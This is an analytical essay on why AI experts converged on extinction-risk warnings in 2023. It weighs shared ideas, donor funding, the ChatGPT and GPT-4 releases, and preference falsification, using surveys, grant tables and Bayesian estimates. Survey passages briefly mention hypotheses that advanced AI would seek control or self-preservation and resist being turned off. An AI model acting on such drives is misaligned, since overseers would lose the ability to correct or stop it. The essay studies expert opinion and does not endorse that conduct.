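Bengio and Hinton each needed an argument before an impressive chatbot could alarm them, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have mattered less to the 2023 convergence than the dates suggest. Three other possible explanations each lead to different predictions: the signatories may all have absorbed the same ideas, a few donors may have funded the warnings, or many experts may have been worried for years and only dared to say so in 2023.

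| Main cause | When views change | Who is most worried | What confidential surveys show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common observation | Soon after the releases | People who have seen what the systems can do | More concern after the event than before |
| Shared ideas | When a person first accepts the argument | People who know the argument | More concern wherever the argument has spread |
| Shared funding | When a grant or a job depends on it, or never, if donors only select | People with grants | Less concern in the whole field than among grantees |
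| New willingness to speak | They don't, only public statements change | The same people as before | About as much concern before the event as after |

Several of these causes can act together. A release that changes minds about AI risk also gives people a reason to read about it, donate and speak up, so timing alone can't distinguish the causes.

### The ideas came first

Shared ideas explain the danger claim better than the speed claim. The argument for danger was in place years before ChatGPT, as were a well-known scientist to make it and an organisation to publicise it. Hinton warned that an AI would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this idea "instrumental convergence" and had been discussing it for well over a decade. The organisers weren't new either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes an earlier open letter on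 AI as an initiative of the institute's founders and Stuart Russell, one of its advisers. Russell later wrote the book that gave Bengio the argument for the danger claim, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

The people who developed these ideas also worked largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. If most readers of their arguments belonged to the same community, few outsiders tested them, and the agreement is weaker evidence that the arguments are right.

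The wording of the 2023 statements is poor evidence for shared ideas, though, because it shows little about how the signatories reached their views. The Center for AI Safety wrote the May statement, and others could only sign or decline. As Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the Center kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign.

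They could have got the idea from films rather than from a specialist literature. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, so the thought of machines turning on people was familiar to almost everyone. This wider source doesn't make the shared idea any better as evidence, since screenwriters had no special knowledge of how AI would turn out.

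### Knowing the argument and being worried

If shared ideas caused the concern, people who know the ideas should be more concerned than people who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

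Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better people knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The contrast looks sharper for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that concept, 15% agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, though the first group had fewer than thirty people.

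Much of the pattern could come from AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but the correlation would look the same if worry led people to read it.

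Other answers in the survey count against the idea that concern depends on the literature. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term. More (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some must have reached these views on their own or picked them up from the news or a film. Self-selection may have inflated both figures, since nine in ten recipients didn't reply.

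Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a short, randomly chosen passage by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner (who forecasts very rapid AI progress) or a WIRED journalist. The WIRED article, which didn't mention human-level AI or extinction, served as a control. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the contrasting passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, the results make it unlikely that a few minutes' reading will persuade a sceptical researcher to worry.

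### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer presentation of the arguments had more effect on a different audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought when they arrived and when they left. Nobody released a new AI system during that hour, so the comparison comes close to measuring the effect of argument without a new capability.

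About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. (The study also gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but that concerns whether the audience moved, not whether AI is dangerous.)

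| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

An argument seems to persuade people mostly when it is new to them, which makes sense if there is only so much to learn from it. The bottom row contains ten people, two of whom changed their answer, so it shows at most that hearing the case again didn't make them more concerned. AI researchers in 2023 could belong near either end of the table. Like the Harvard newcomers, most knew little of the safety literature, but they knew a great deal about AI, and Field's short readings hardly changed the minds of people who did.

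The study has serious selection problems. Everyone had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived with a median estimate of about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. There was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may want to please him, even anonymously. The surveys covered only one evening, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

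Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's familiarity with the arguments and their worry on arrival, which seems to contradict Field. Selection may explain the difference: if both curiosity and worry bring people to a talk, the newcomers who attend will be more worried than most newcomers, which narrows the gap between them and people who already know the arguments. But by the end of the evening the less familiar attendees were more worried than the others, so concern doesn't simply increase with knowledge of the arguments.

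The Harvard audience had also been exposed to chatbots for more than three years, so the study shows what argument can add for people who have already seen capable AI. It doesn't show how the same talk would have affected listeners in 2019, when they could have replied that no machine could hold a conversation.

### Who organised and paid for the statements

Physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune. Elon Musk paid for its first programme of research grants and later signed its pause letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* names the Musk Foundation as the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about $4.2 million. The institute's *Finances*, however, names Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as its largest donor "by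 far". Part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment.

The Center for AI Safety depended much more on one source of funding. Open Philanthropy recommended these grants, and the foundation Good Ventures lists the first three, including the April one in *Center for AI Safety* (2023).

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
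| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about one more year |

The Center had thus received about $10.6 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in the months before it published its statement. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles American tax filings, attributes about 70% of the grants recorded for 2023 and 2024 to Good Ventures ($9.2 million of $13.0 million). Open Philanthropy had also given the Future of Life Institute around $1.9 million over the years, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, so one grant-maker had supported both organisers.

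One organisation's accounts can't show how concentrated the field's funding was, but the main funder recognised the problem. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, writes that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source like Good Ventures, and that it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to encourage this.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to the Center can hardly have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. Open Philanthropy already wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and was funding an organisation that shared this aim. The April grant came only a few weeks after GPT-4, but it renewed existing support. So the money behind the May statement reflected a judgement that Open Philanthropy had mostly made before the two releases.

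### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, made the charge before either statement existed. On 13 December 2022, Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give priority to AI risk.)

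Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, explain how this might work. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and study four places where it maintains itself: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, the Center for AI Safety's February 2023 grant paid for a fellowship to bring philosophers into the field and for prizes at a leading conference. A student might join a reading group, read the community's forums, follow its advice into a job at an AI company, and find that the same people are briefing journalists and politicians, without anyone having said anything insincere.

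Ahmed and colleagues also point to the money that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, put into the field through the FTX Future Fund in 2022. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November. Its collapse is close to a natural experiment, because the field lost a large donor in the same month that ChatGPT came out, and public warnings then multiplied. That increase would be surprising if warnings closely followed the supply of money. But earlier grants had already paid for staff and reputations, which don't disappear with the donor, and Good Ventures was still giving.

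Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper, grouping seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL and tracing them to twentieth-century eugenics. According to the summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse belong to the same ideology, and that sympathetic billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it. They add that talk of safety lets companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing to workers, users and the environment.

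The link to eugenics, even if it is sound, is not evidence against the danger claim, because an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. But if the founders of the AI companies and the people warning about them drew on the same movements, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Gebru and Torres accept that people who work on human-level AI may be unaware of their closeness to these movements. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a signatory with no visible connection to the movements doesn't count against it.

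### Signatories without grants

Defenders of the statements can reply that many signatories didn't need such money. Hinton had spent ten years at Google. The list kept by the Center for AI Safety includes Microsoft's chief scientific officer, the retired computer scientist Andrew Barto and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have given him a say in it either. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that in March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from the institute over its approach, which he would be unlikely to do if he controlled it. Tallinn, by contrast, has both donated money and sat on the five-member board from the start.

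The reply works against the cruder accusation that donors bought opinions, but it works less well for signatories from outside AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. That is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but it isn't a separate assessment of AI. People like him don't depend on the field's money, but most of them also have no evidence that the public lacks. Company heads do have such evidence, but they also have an interest in warning of danger, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

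Funding can also shape what the public hears even if no signatory receives a grant. Donors paid for an organisation that wrote a one-sentence statement, asked famous people to sign it and briefed the press, while people who disagreed had nothing comparable to sign.

Some of the evidence that would settle the matter probably exists. Someone could match the signatories against published grants and check whether those without grants were as worried as those with them. The dates of people's first recorded warnings would also help, because a warning that came before any grant can't be its result. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Open Philanthropy employee lukeprog says he has believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. If that is typical, donors mostly hired people who already agreed with them. The number of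 experts who declined the Center's request to sign would be the most useful evidence.

### Saying what they already thought

The event may also have changed what experts were willing to say without changing what they believed. The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known account of how this happens, partly to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. He uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. People who fear ridicule or punishment keep quiet, and because others do the same, each underestimates how many people agree with them.

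Kuran's central idea is that people have different thresholds for speaking. In a hypothetical group of ten worried researchers, the first will speak regardless of what the others do, the second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks and nobody follows. If ChatGPT then makes the second researcher slightly bolder, so that he needs only one other to have spoken, he speaks, then the third does, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have. An observer would see the number of researchers voicing concern rise from one to ten, although none of them had become more worried.

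The Center for AI Safety wrote in its introduction to the statement that voicing concerns about the most severe risks "can be difficult", and that the statement should help to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share them. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher may have heard in private from a dozen worried colleagues without knowing whether those colleagues have heard from each other, and a published list of names removes that doubt.

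Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously shared their worries only in private. Hendrycks had an interest in saying this, because hidden support made his cause look stronger, but Hinton's remark about self-censorship at companies is consistent with it. The statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to the AI companies, where employees signed it. An organiser trying to start the chain reaction Kuran describes would also begin with well-known people.

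The surveys fit this explanation surprisingly well. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, public warnings of extinction went from rare to common, while researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. We would expect this if ChatGPT and GPT-4 mainly led people to voice opinions they already held, but also if a few hundred people became much more alarmed in a field of many thousands. We could tell these apart by checking what the signatories said in private before November 2022, perhaps in old emails, some of which lawsuits have already made public. Willingness to speak can't explain why researchers' forecasts of AI progress shifted by thirteen years, because they had no need to hide their forecasts in an anonymous survey.

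Fear of embarrassment may also matter less than it seems. In the same comment, lukeprog says he and Yudkowsky differ mainly because of how confident each thinks anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and less because of what either feels able to say in public. People can also keep quiet about opinions of the opposite kind. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of the journal issue in which both critical papers appeared, who think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about the industry.

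### What a released opinion is worth

Opinions that people formed separately and only revealed together are stronger evidence than opinions that one event produced. Suppose, as before, that a researcher has a 60% chance of being privately worried if the danger claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The next table shows how the likelihood ratios of a public warning and of silence change as the social penalty for speaking falls.

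| Situation | Ratio of a warning | Ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Risky: 10% of worried researchers speak | 2 | 0.97 |
| Safe: 60% of worried researchers speak | 2 | 0.78 |
| Fashionable: 60% of the worried speak, and 20% of the others join in | 1.4 | 0.82 |

As long as only worried people speak, a warning is exactly as strong evidence after the release as it would have been before. If ten warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent given the truth, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. But if all ten opinions were formed by watching the same event, and that event's ratio is at most 4, their combined ratio is also at most 4.

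However, a colleague's silence, which is almost no evidence while speaking is risky, becomes modest evidence against the claim once speaking is safe, and there are many more quiet colleagues than signatories. Fashion also weakens the evidence from those who do speak. Kuran noted that after a revolution, people who had been content under the old regime decide that they always opposed it. Similarly, a researcher who had never thought about extinction could have decided in June 2023 that it had long been a worry.

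The figure of a thousand also depends on the private opinions being independent, and they probably weren't. Someone who had been quietly worried since 2015 may well have got the idea from Russell or an online forum.

The statement may also have created some of the agreement it was meant to reveal. *AISN #65*, a later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes the 2023 statement as intended to "establish a consensus" about AI risks. In ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, the AI executive Connor Leahy said the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real. The list of signatories could make it common knowledge only that certain people were worried, and anyone who became worried because of the list was following them.

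### The hypothesis and the occasion

For many people in 2023, these causes worked together. The literature on AI risk proposed that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led many to take this hypothesis seriously, and funded organisations gave them statements to sign.

When causes depend on each other to have an effect, there is no single answer to how much of the convergence each one explains. Suppose these are the shares of researchers who would publicly warn about extinction.

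| | Doesn't know the argument | Knows the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 5% | 10% |
| After the event | 10% | 60% |

Together, the argument and the event raise the share by 55 percentage points. Without either one, the share would fall from 60% to 10%, so each seems to account for 50 points, which adds up to 100 rather than 55. We could add the causes one at a time instead, but then the result depends on the order. Someone who had read about AI risk in 2015 would give the argument 5 points and ChatGPT 50, while someone who tried ChatGPT first would do the reverse. Averaging the two results gives 27.5 points each, but this is only a convention for sharing credit.

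Better data could replace the invented numbers. If we grouped researchers' answers from 2022 and 2023 by how well they knew the arguments, we could estimate all four cells and see how strongly the causes depend on each other. But the more they depend on each other, the less meaningful it is to divide the credit between them.

The causes also produced one another. Torres told Popular Science, in *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that believers in a long and glorious human future had "hyped-up" human-level AI as a saviour, that billionaires bought into it, and that companies then started building what they took to be its precursors. If so, the ideas helped to cause ChatGPT as well as the alarm about it:

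ideas → money → companies → event → opinions

with a second arrow running directly from ideas to opinions. Holding the event fixed would then remove part of what the ideas did, and holding the ideas fixed would remove part of the reason there was an event to react to. Conviction and money could decide that somebody would try to build such a system, but they couldn't decide that it would go on to answer 59 out of 60 biology questions correctly.

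## An estimate of the weight that remains

We may not be able to divide the credit between causes that depend on each other, but we can still estimate how far someone who heard all these people in 2023 should have shifted their view of AI risk. The formula for readings of one event gives a figure, but nobody has measured its inputs, so all of them here are assumptions. The estimate is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

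### Sorting the opinions by cause

People whose opinions have the same cause go into one group, and each group gets one likelihood ratio.

We put everyone who judged the claims by looking at ChatGPT and GPT-4 in one group, including those whose views didn't change. We assume ten such readers, six of whom say the event favours the claim and four of whom say it doesn't. These numbers are not a count of real people, some of whom fit the group badly. Hinton only half belongs in it, because PaLM and his own research were much of the reason he changed his mind.

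Earlier writers such as Yudkowsky and Russell form another group. They drew on a common stock of arguments, so we count the whole group once. We give it a ratio of 1.5, slightly more than the 1.3 for one careful reader's acceptance of an argument in the earlier example.

The officials behind the chip export controls get a ratio of 1.1 for the speed claim, because people are a little more likely to treat chips as a strategic asset if AI is advancing quickly. They get a ratio of 1 for the danger claim because they took no position on it.

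| | Speed claim | Danger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the event (assumed) | 25% | 5% |
| Chance that the ideal reading of the event is right, a (assumed) | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Chance that a reader matches the ideal reading, p (assumed) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Surplus of yes readings, d (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio from the ten readers (calculated) | 2.85 | 1.17 |
| Ratio from earlier writers (assumed) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
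| Ratio from export-control officials (assumed) | 1.1 | 1 |
| Combined ratio (calculated) | 4.7 | 1.76 |
| Belief afterwards (calculated) | 61% | 8.5% |

### The speed claim

As in the earlier example, two more yes readings than no readings give a ratio of 2.85. Multiplying by 1.5 and 1.1 gives 4.7, which raises odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 4.7 to 3, or 61%. Someone who listened only to the six who agreed, and treated them as independent, would get a ratio of 1.86⁶ = 41 and be 93% confident.

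The starting belief of 25% is close to the 28% that the 2022 survey of AI researchers implied for 2043, but other starting points are defensible. When the same survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2050, according to Grace and colleagues. That suggests about 7.5% by 2043, and from that starting point the same evidence would raise the speed claim only to 28%. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, an analysis of expert surveys, puts the median expert's probability of full automation by 2048 at 20%, which also suggests a starting belief below 25%.

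Experts' dates also shifted before ChatGPT existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers who had answered in 2016 moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076 when asked again in 2019. This fourteen-year shift was about as large as the one after GPT-4, but in the opposite direction. The 25% figure is therefore not a firm measurement of what experts believed.

### The danger claim

For danger, we assume that the ideal reading of the event is right only 55% of the time, because GPT-4's abilities were weak evidence about whether people could control more advanced systems. The same six-to-four split then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.17. Including the earlier writers raises the ratio to 1.76, which moves a 5% belief to 8.5%.

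We can check the ratio of 1.17 against the speed claim. The ten readers alone would raise belief in the speed claim from 25% to 49%. If catastrophe is twice as likely when human-level AI comes early, that change would raise a 5% belief in catastrophe to 5.9%, close to the 5.8% that a ratio of 1.17 gives.

The link between speed and danger could be stronger than that. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction from AI when told to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. In the extreme case, where only early arrival can lead to catastrophe, the readers would raise a 5% belief to 9.7%, and the earlier writers would bring it to 14%. So 8.5% could be too low for someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from AI arriving before anyone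 is ready.

The estimate may also be too high. Most of the rise comes from the earlier writers, and a starting belief from 2022 may already reflect their arguments. That belief predates ChatGPT, but Russell's book had been out for three years. AI Impacts even gave researchers a summary of Russell's argument in that survey, and 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. If the 5% already reflects his argument, multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice, and the result without that step is 5.8%. The multiplication also assumes that the groups are independent given the truth, which is doubtful because Bengio, one of the readers, took his argument from Russell.

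The six-to-four split is also generous. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, 54% of researchers gave Russell's problem one of those two ratings, slightly fewer than before. If the readers had split evenly on danger, their ratio would be 1 and the result would be 7.3%, so the split has little effect on the result.

The starting belief makes far more difference. The next table applies the same ratio of 1.76 to other estimates that people gave before GPT-4.

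| Source of the starting belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament, median | 0.38% | 0.7% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019, median | 2% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament, median | 3% | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022, median | 5% | 8.5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022, mean | 14% | 22% |

The tournament's figures cover only extinction by 2100, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is much larger than anything the 2023 convergence could produce. A quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%. Taken literally, that means no evidence could change their estimate, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

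### The input that matters most

The speed estimate depends heavily on *a*, the chance that an ideal reading of the event is right. The table varies *a* and holds the other ratios fixed.

| a | Ceiling | Belief with 10 readers, split 6 to 4 | Belief with 100 readers, split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 43% | 45% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 61% | 69% |
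| 0.9 | 9 | 71% | 83% |

Increasing the number of experts from ten to a hundred raises the belief by eight points when a = 0.8. Increasing a from 0.6 to 0.9 raises it by 28 points with ten experts and by 38 points with a hundred. The figures for a hundred experts would be the same with a thousand experts, or with ten who all said yes.

The right row depends on what the person knew in November 2022. Someone who had missed GPT-3 and everything after it could reasonably treat the whole jump as a ratio of 4, which is the row for 0.8. For someone who had followed the field, GPT-4 justified a ratio of about 2, or about 1.5 after allowing for exam scores and fluent prose that overstated its ability. Those ratios correspond to the rows for 0.67 and 0.6, so that person should end up between 43% and 49%. The 61% is therefore an estimate for a newcomer. The row for 0.9 needs a ratio of 9, which is too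 high for either person.

The readers' skill also matters when there are only ten of them. If each matches the ideal reading 75% of the time, we'd expect a split of about seven to three or eight to two. A split of six to four is more typical of readers who match it 60% of the time. With p = 0.6, the ratio from the ten readers is only 1.6, and the result drops from 61% to 47%. With a hundred readers, the choice between these two skill levels no longer affects the result, because a surplus of twenty is enough to establish the ideal reading at either level.

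### Ways to count wrong

Several mistakes can produce a very different answer from the same ten people. The table shows the effect of each on the newcomer's 61%.

| Mistake | Speed claim |
|---|---|
| Treat the readers as independent, but include the dissenters | 65% |
| Leave out the dissenters, but treat the event as shared | 69% |
| Leave out the dissenters and treat the rest as independent | 96% |
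| Count ChatGPT and GPT-4 as two unrelated events | 82% |
| Give the readers' agreement no weight | 35% |

Neither of the first two mistakes is serious by itself in this example. If we include the dissenters, they cancel most of the yes readings, leaving little to overcount. If we treat the event as shared, the ceiling limits the error from ignoring the dissenters. Together, the two mistakes turn a modest case into near certainty, and people tend to make them together because a list of signatories leaves out those who declined to sign.

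It is also easy to count the event twice by starting from a belief that already includes it. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers had seen GPT-4, so the 2022 survey is the better starting point, even though it is smaller and older. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the 28% in the 2022 survey to 65%, but raises the 42% that the 2023 survey implies for 2043 to 77%. Similarly, someone who read the event perfectly and moved from 25% to 57% has nothing more to learn from other people's readings of it. The views of the earlier writers and officials can raise that person's estimate to 69%, but also multiplying by the readers' ratio would count the event again and raise it to 86%.

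It is harder to correct for choosing experts because they changed their minds. Reporters sought out Hinton because he had left Google to warn people, and few wrote about researchers who tried GPT-4 and carried on as before. Anyone looking for six alarmed scientists in a large field would find them whether or not the claim was true, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as when a donor hires only worried researchers. The six-to-four split is evidence only if we picked the ten without knowing how they had reacted.

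*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes two surveys that show how much the choice of experts can matter. Of the 170 people who answered a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 had attended a conference on human-level AI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. Their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honour for senior researchers, about superintelligence. Of those who replied, 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Superintelligence is more advanced than high-level machine intelligence, so the difference in questions explains part of the gap, but the two groups were also very different.

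The AI Impacts surveys are a much better guide than a list of famous names or the self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, but their respondents aren't fully representative either. In 2023, people with at least a thousand citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and people in industry were 61% as likely.

Agreement among people who all watched the same demonstration still counts as evidence, unless the event had no bearing on the claim or the readers were no better than chance. Shared evidence keeps even a huge group from being infallible, but Dietrich and Spiekermann showed that larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones. The readers' opinions in the example are worth hearing because they could have moved the newcomer far in either direction. If four readers had said yes and six no, the newcomer should have ended at 16% instead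 of 61%.

### What a second event would add

Unlike additional readers, another event can raise the ceiling. In the earlier example, two events that mislead for unrelated reasons have a joint ceiling of 16 instead of 4.

Real events usually fall somewhere between separate and identical. Let c be the correlation between their errors, so that 0 means they mislead for unrelated reasons and 1 means they always mislead together. If both events point to yes, the ceiling is

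[a × (c + (1 − c) × a)] ÷ [(1 − a) × (c + (1 − c) × (1 − a))]

The top line is the chance that both events are right, and the bottom line is the chance that both are wrong. With a = 0.8, this gives:

| Correlation between the events' errors | Joint ceiling | Highest belief, from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 57% |

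Even a small overlap lowers the joint ceiling substantially. A correlation of 0.1 removes more than a quarter of it, and 0.5 removes more than 60%, because two events are so convincing together only when they are unlikely to both be wrong. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds that combined numerical estimates are similarly sensitive to dependence.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably belong near the bottom of the table, because if text prediction is a dead end, both releases misled people for the same reason. They aren't perfectly correlated, since GPT-4 could have been barely better than its predecessor, which would have been a sign that progress was stalling. But at a correlation of 0.8, counting them separately raises the ceiling only from 4 to 4.6, so it makes sense to count them as one event.

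More independent evidence would have to come from an event that could mislead for a different reason. If LeCun's proposed design, which learns a model of the world and plans with it, had produced an equally capable system in 2023, a dead end in text prediction would not have been enough to make both successes misleading. Some correlation would remain, because both approaches depend on large neural networks and cheap computing power. A rival company's chatbot, built in much the same way as ChatGPT, would have added far less evidence.

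For the danger claim, a second event of the same quality would hardly help. Two completely separate events with a = 0.55 have a joint ceiling of about 1.5, which can raise a 5% belief only to 7%. Seven such events would be needed to match one with a = 0.8. Evidence about whether capable agents stay within the limits their developers set would help much more.
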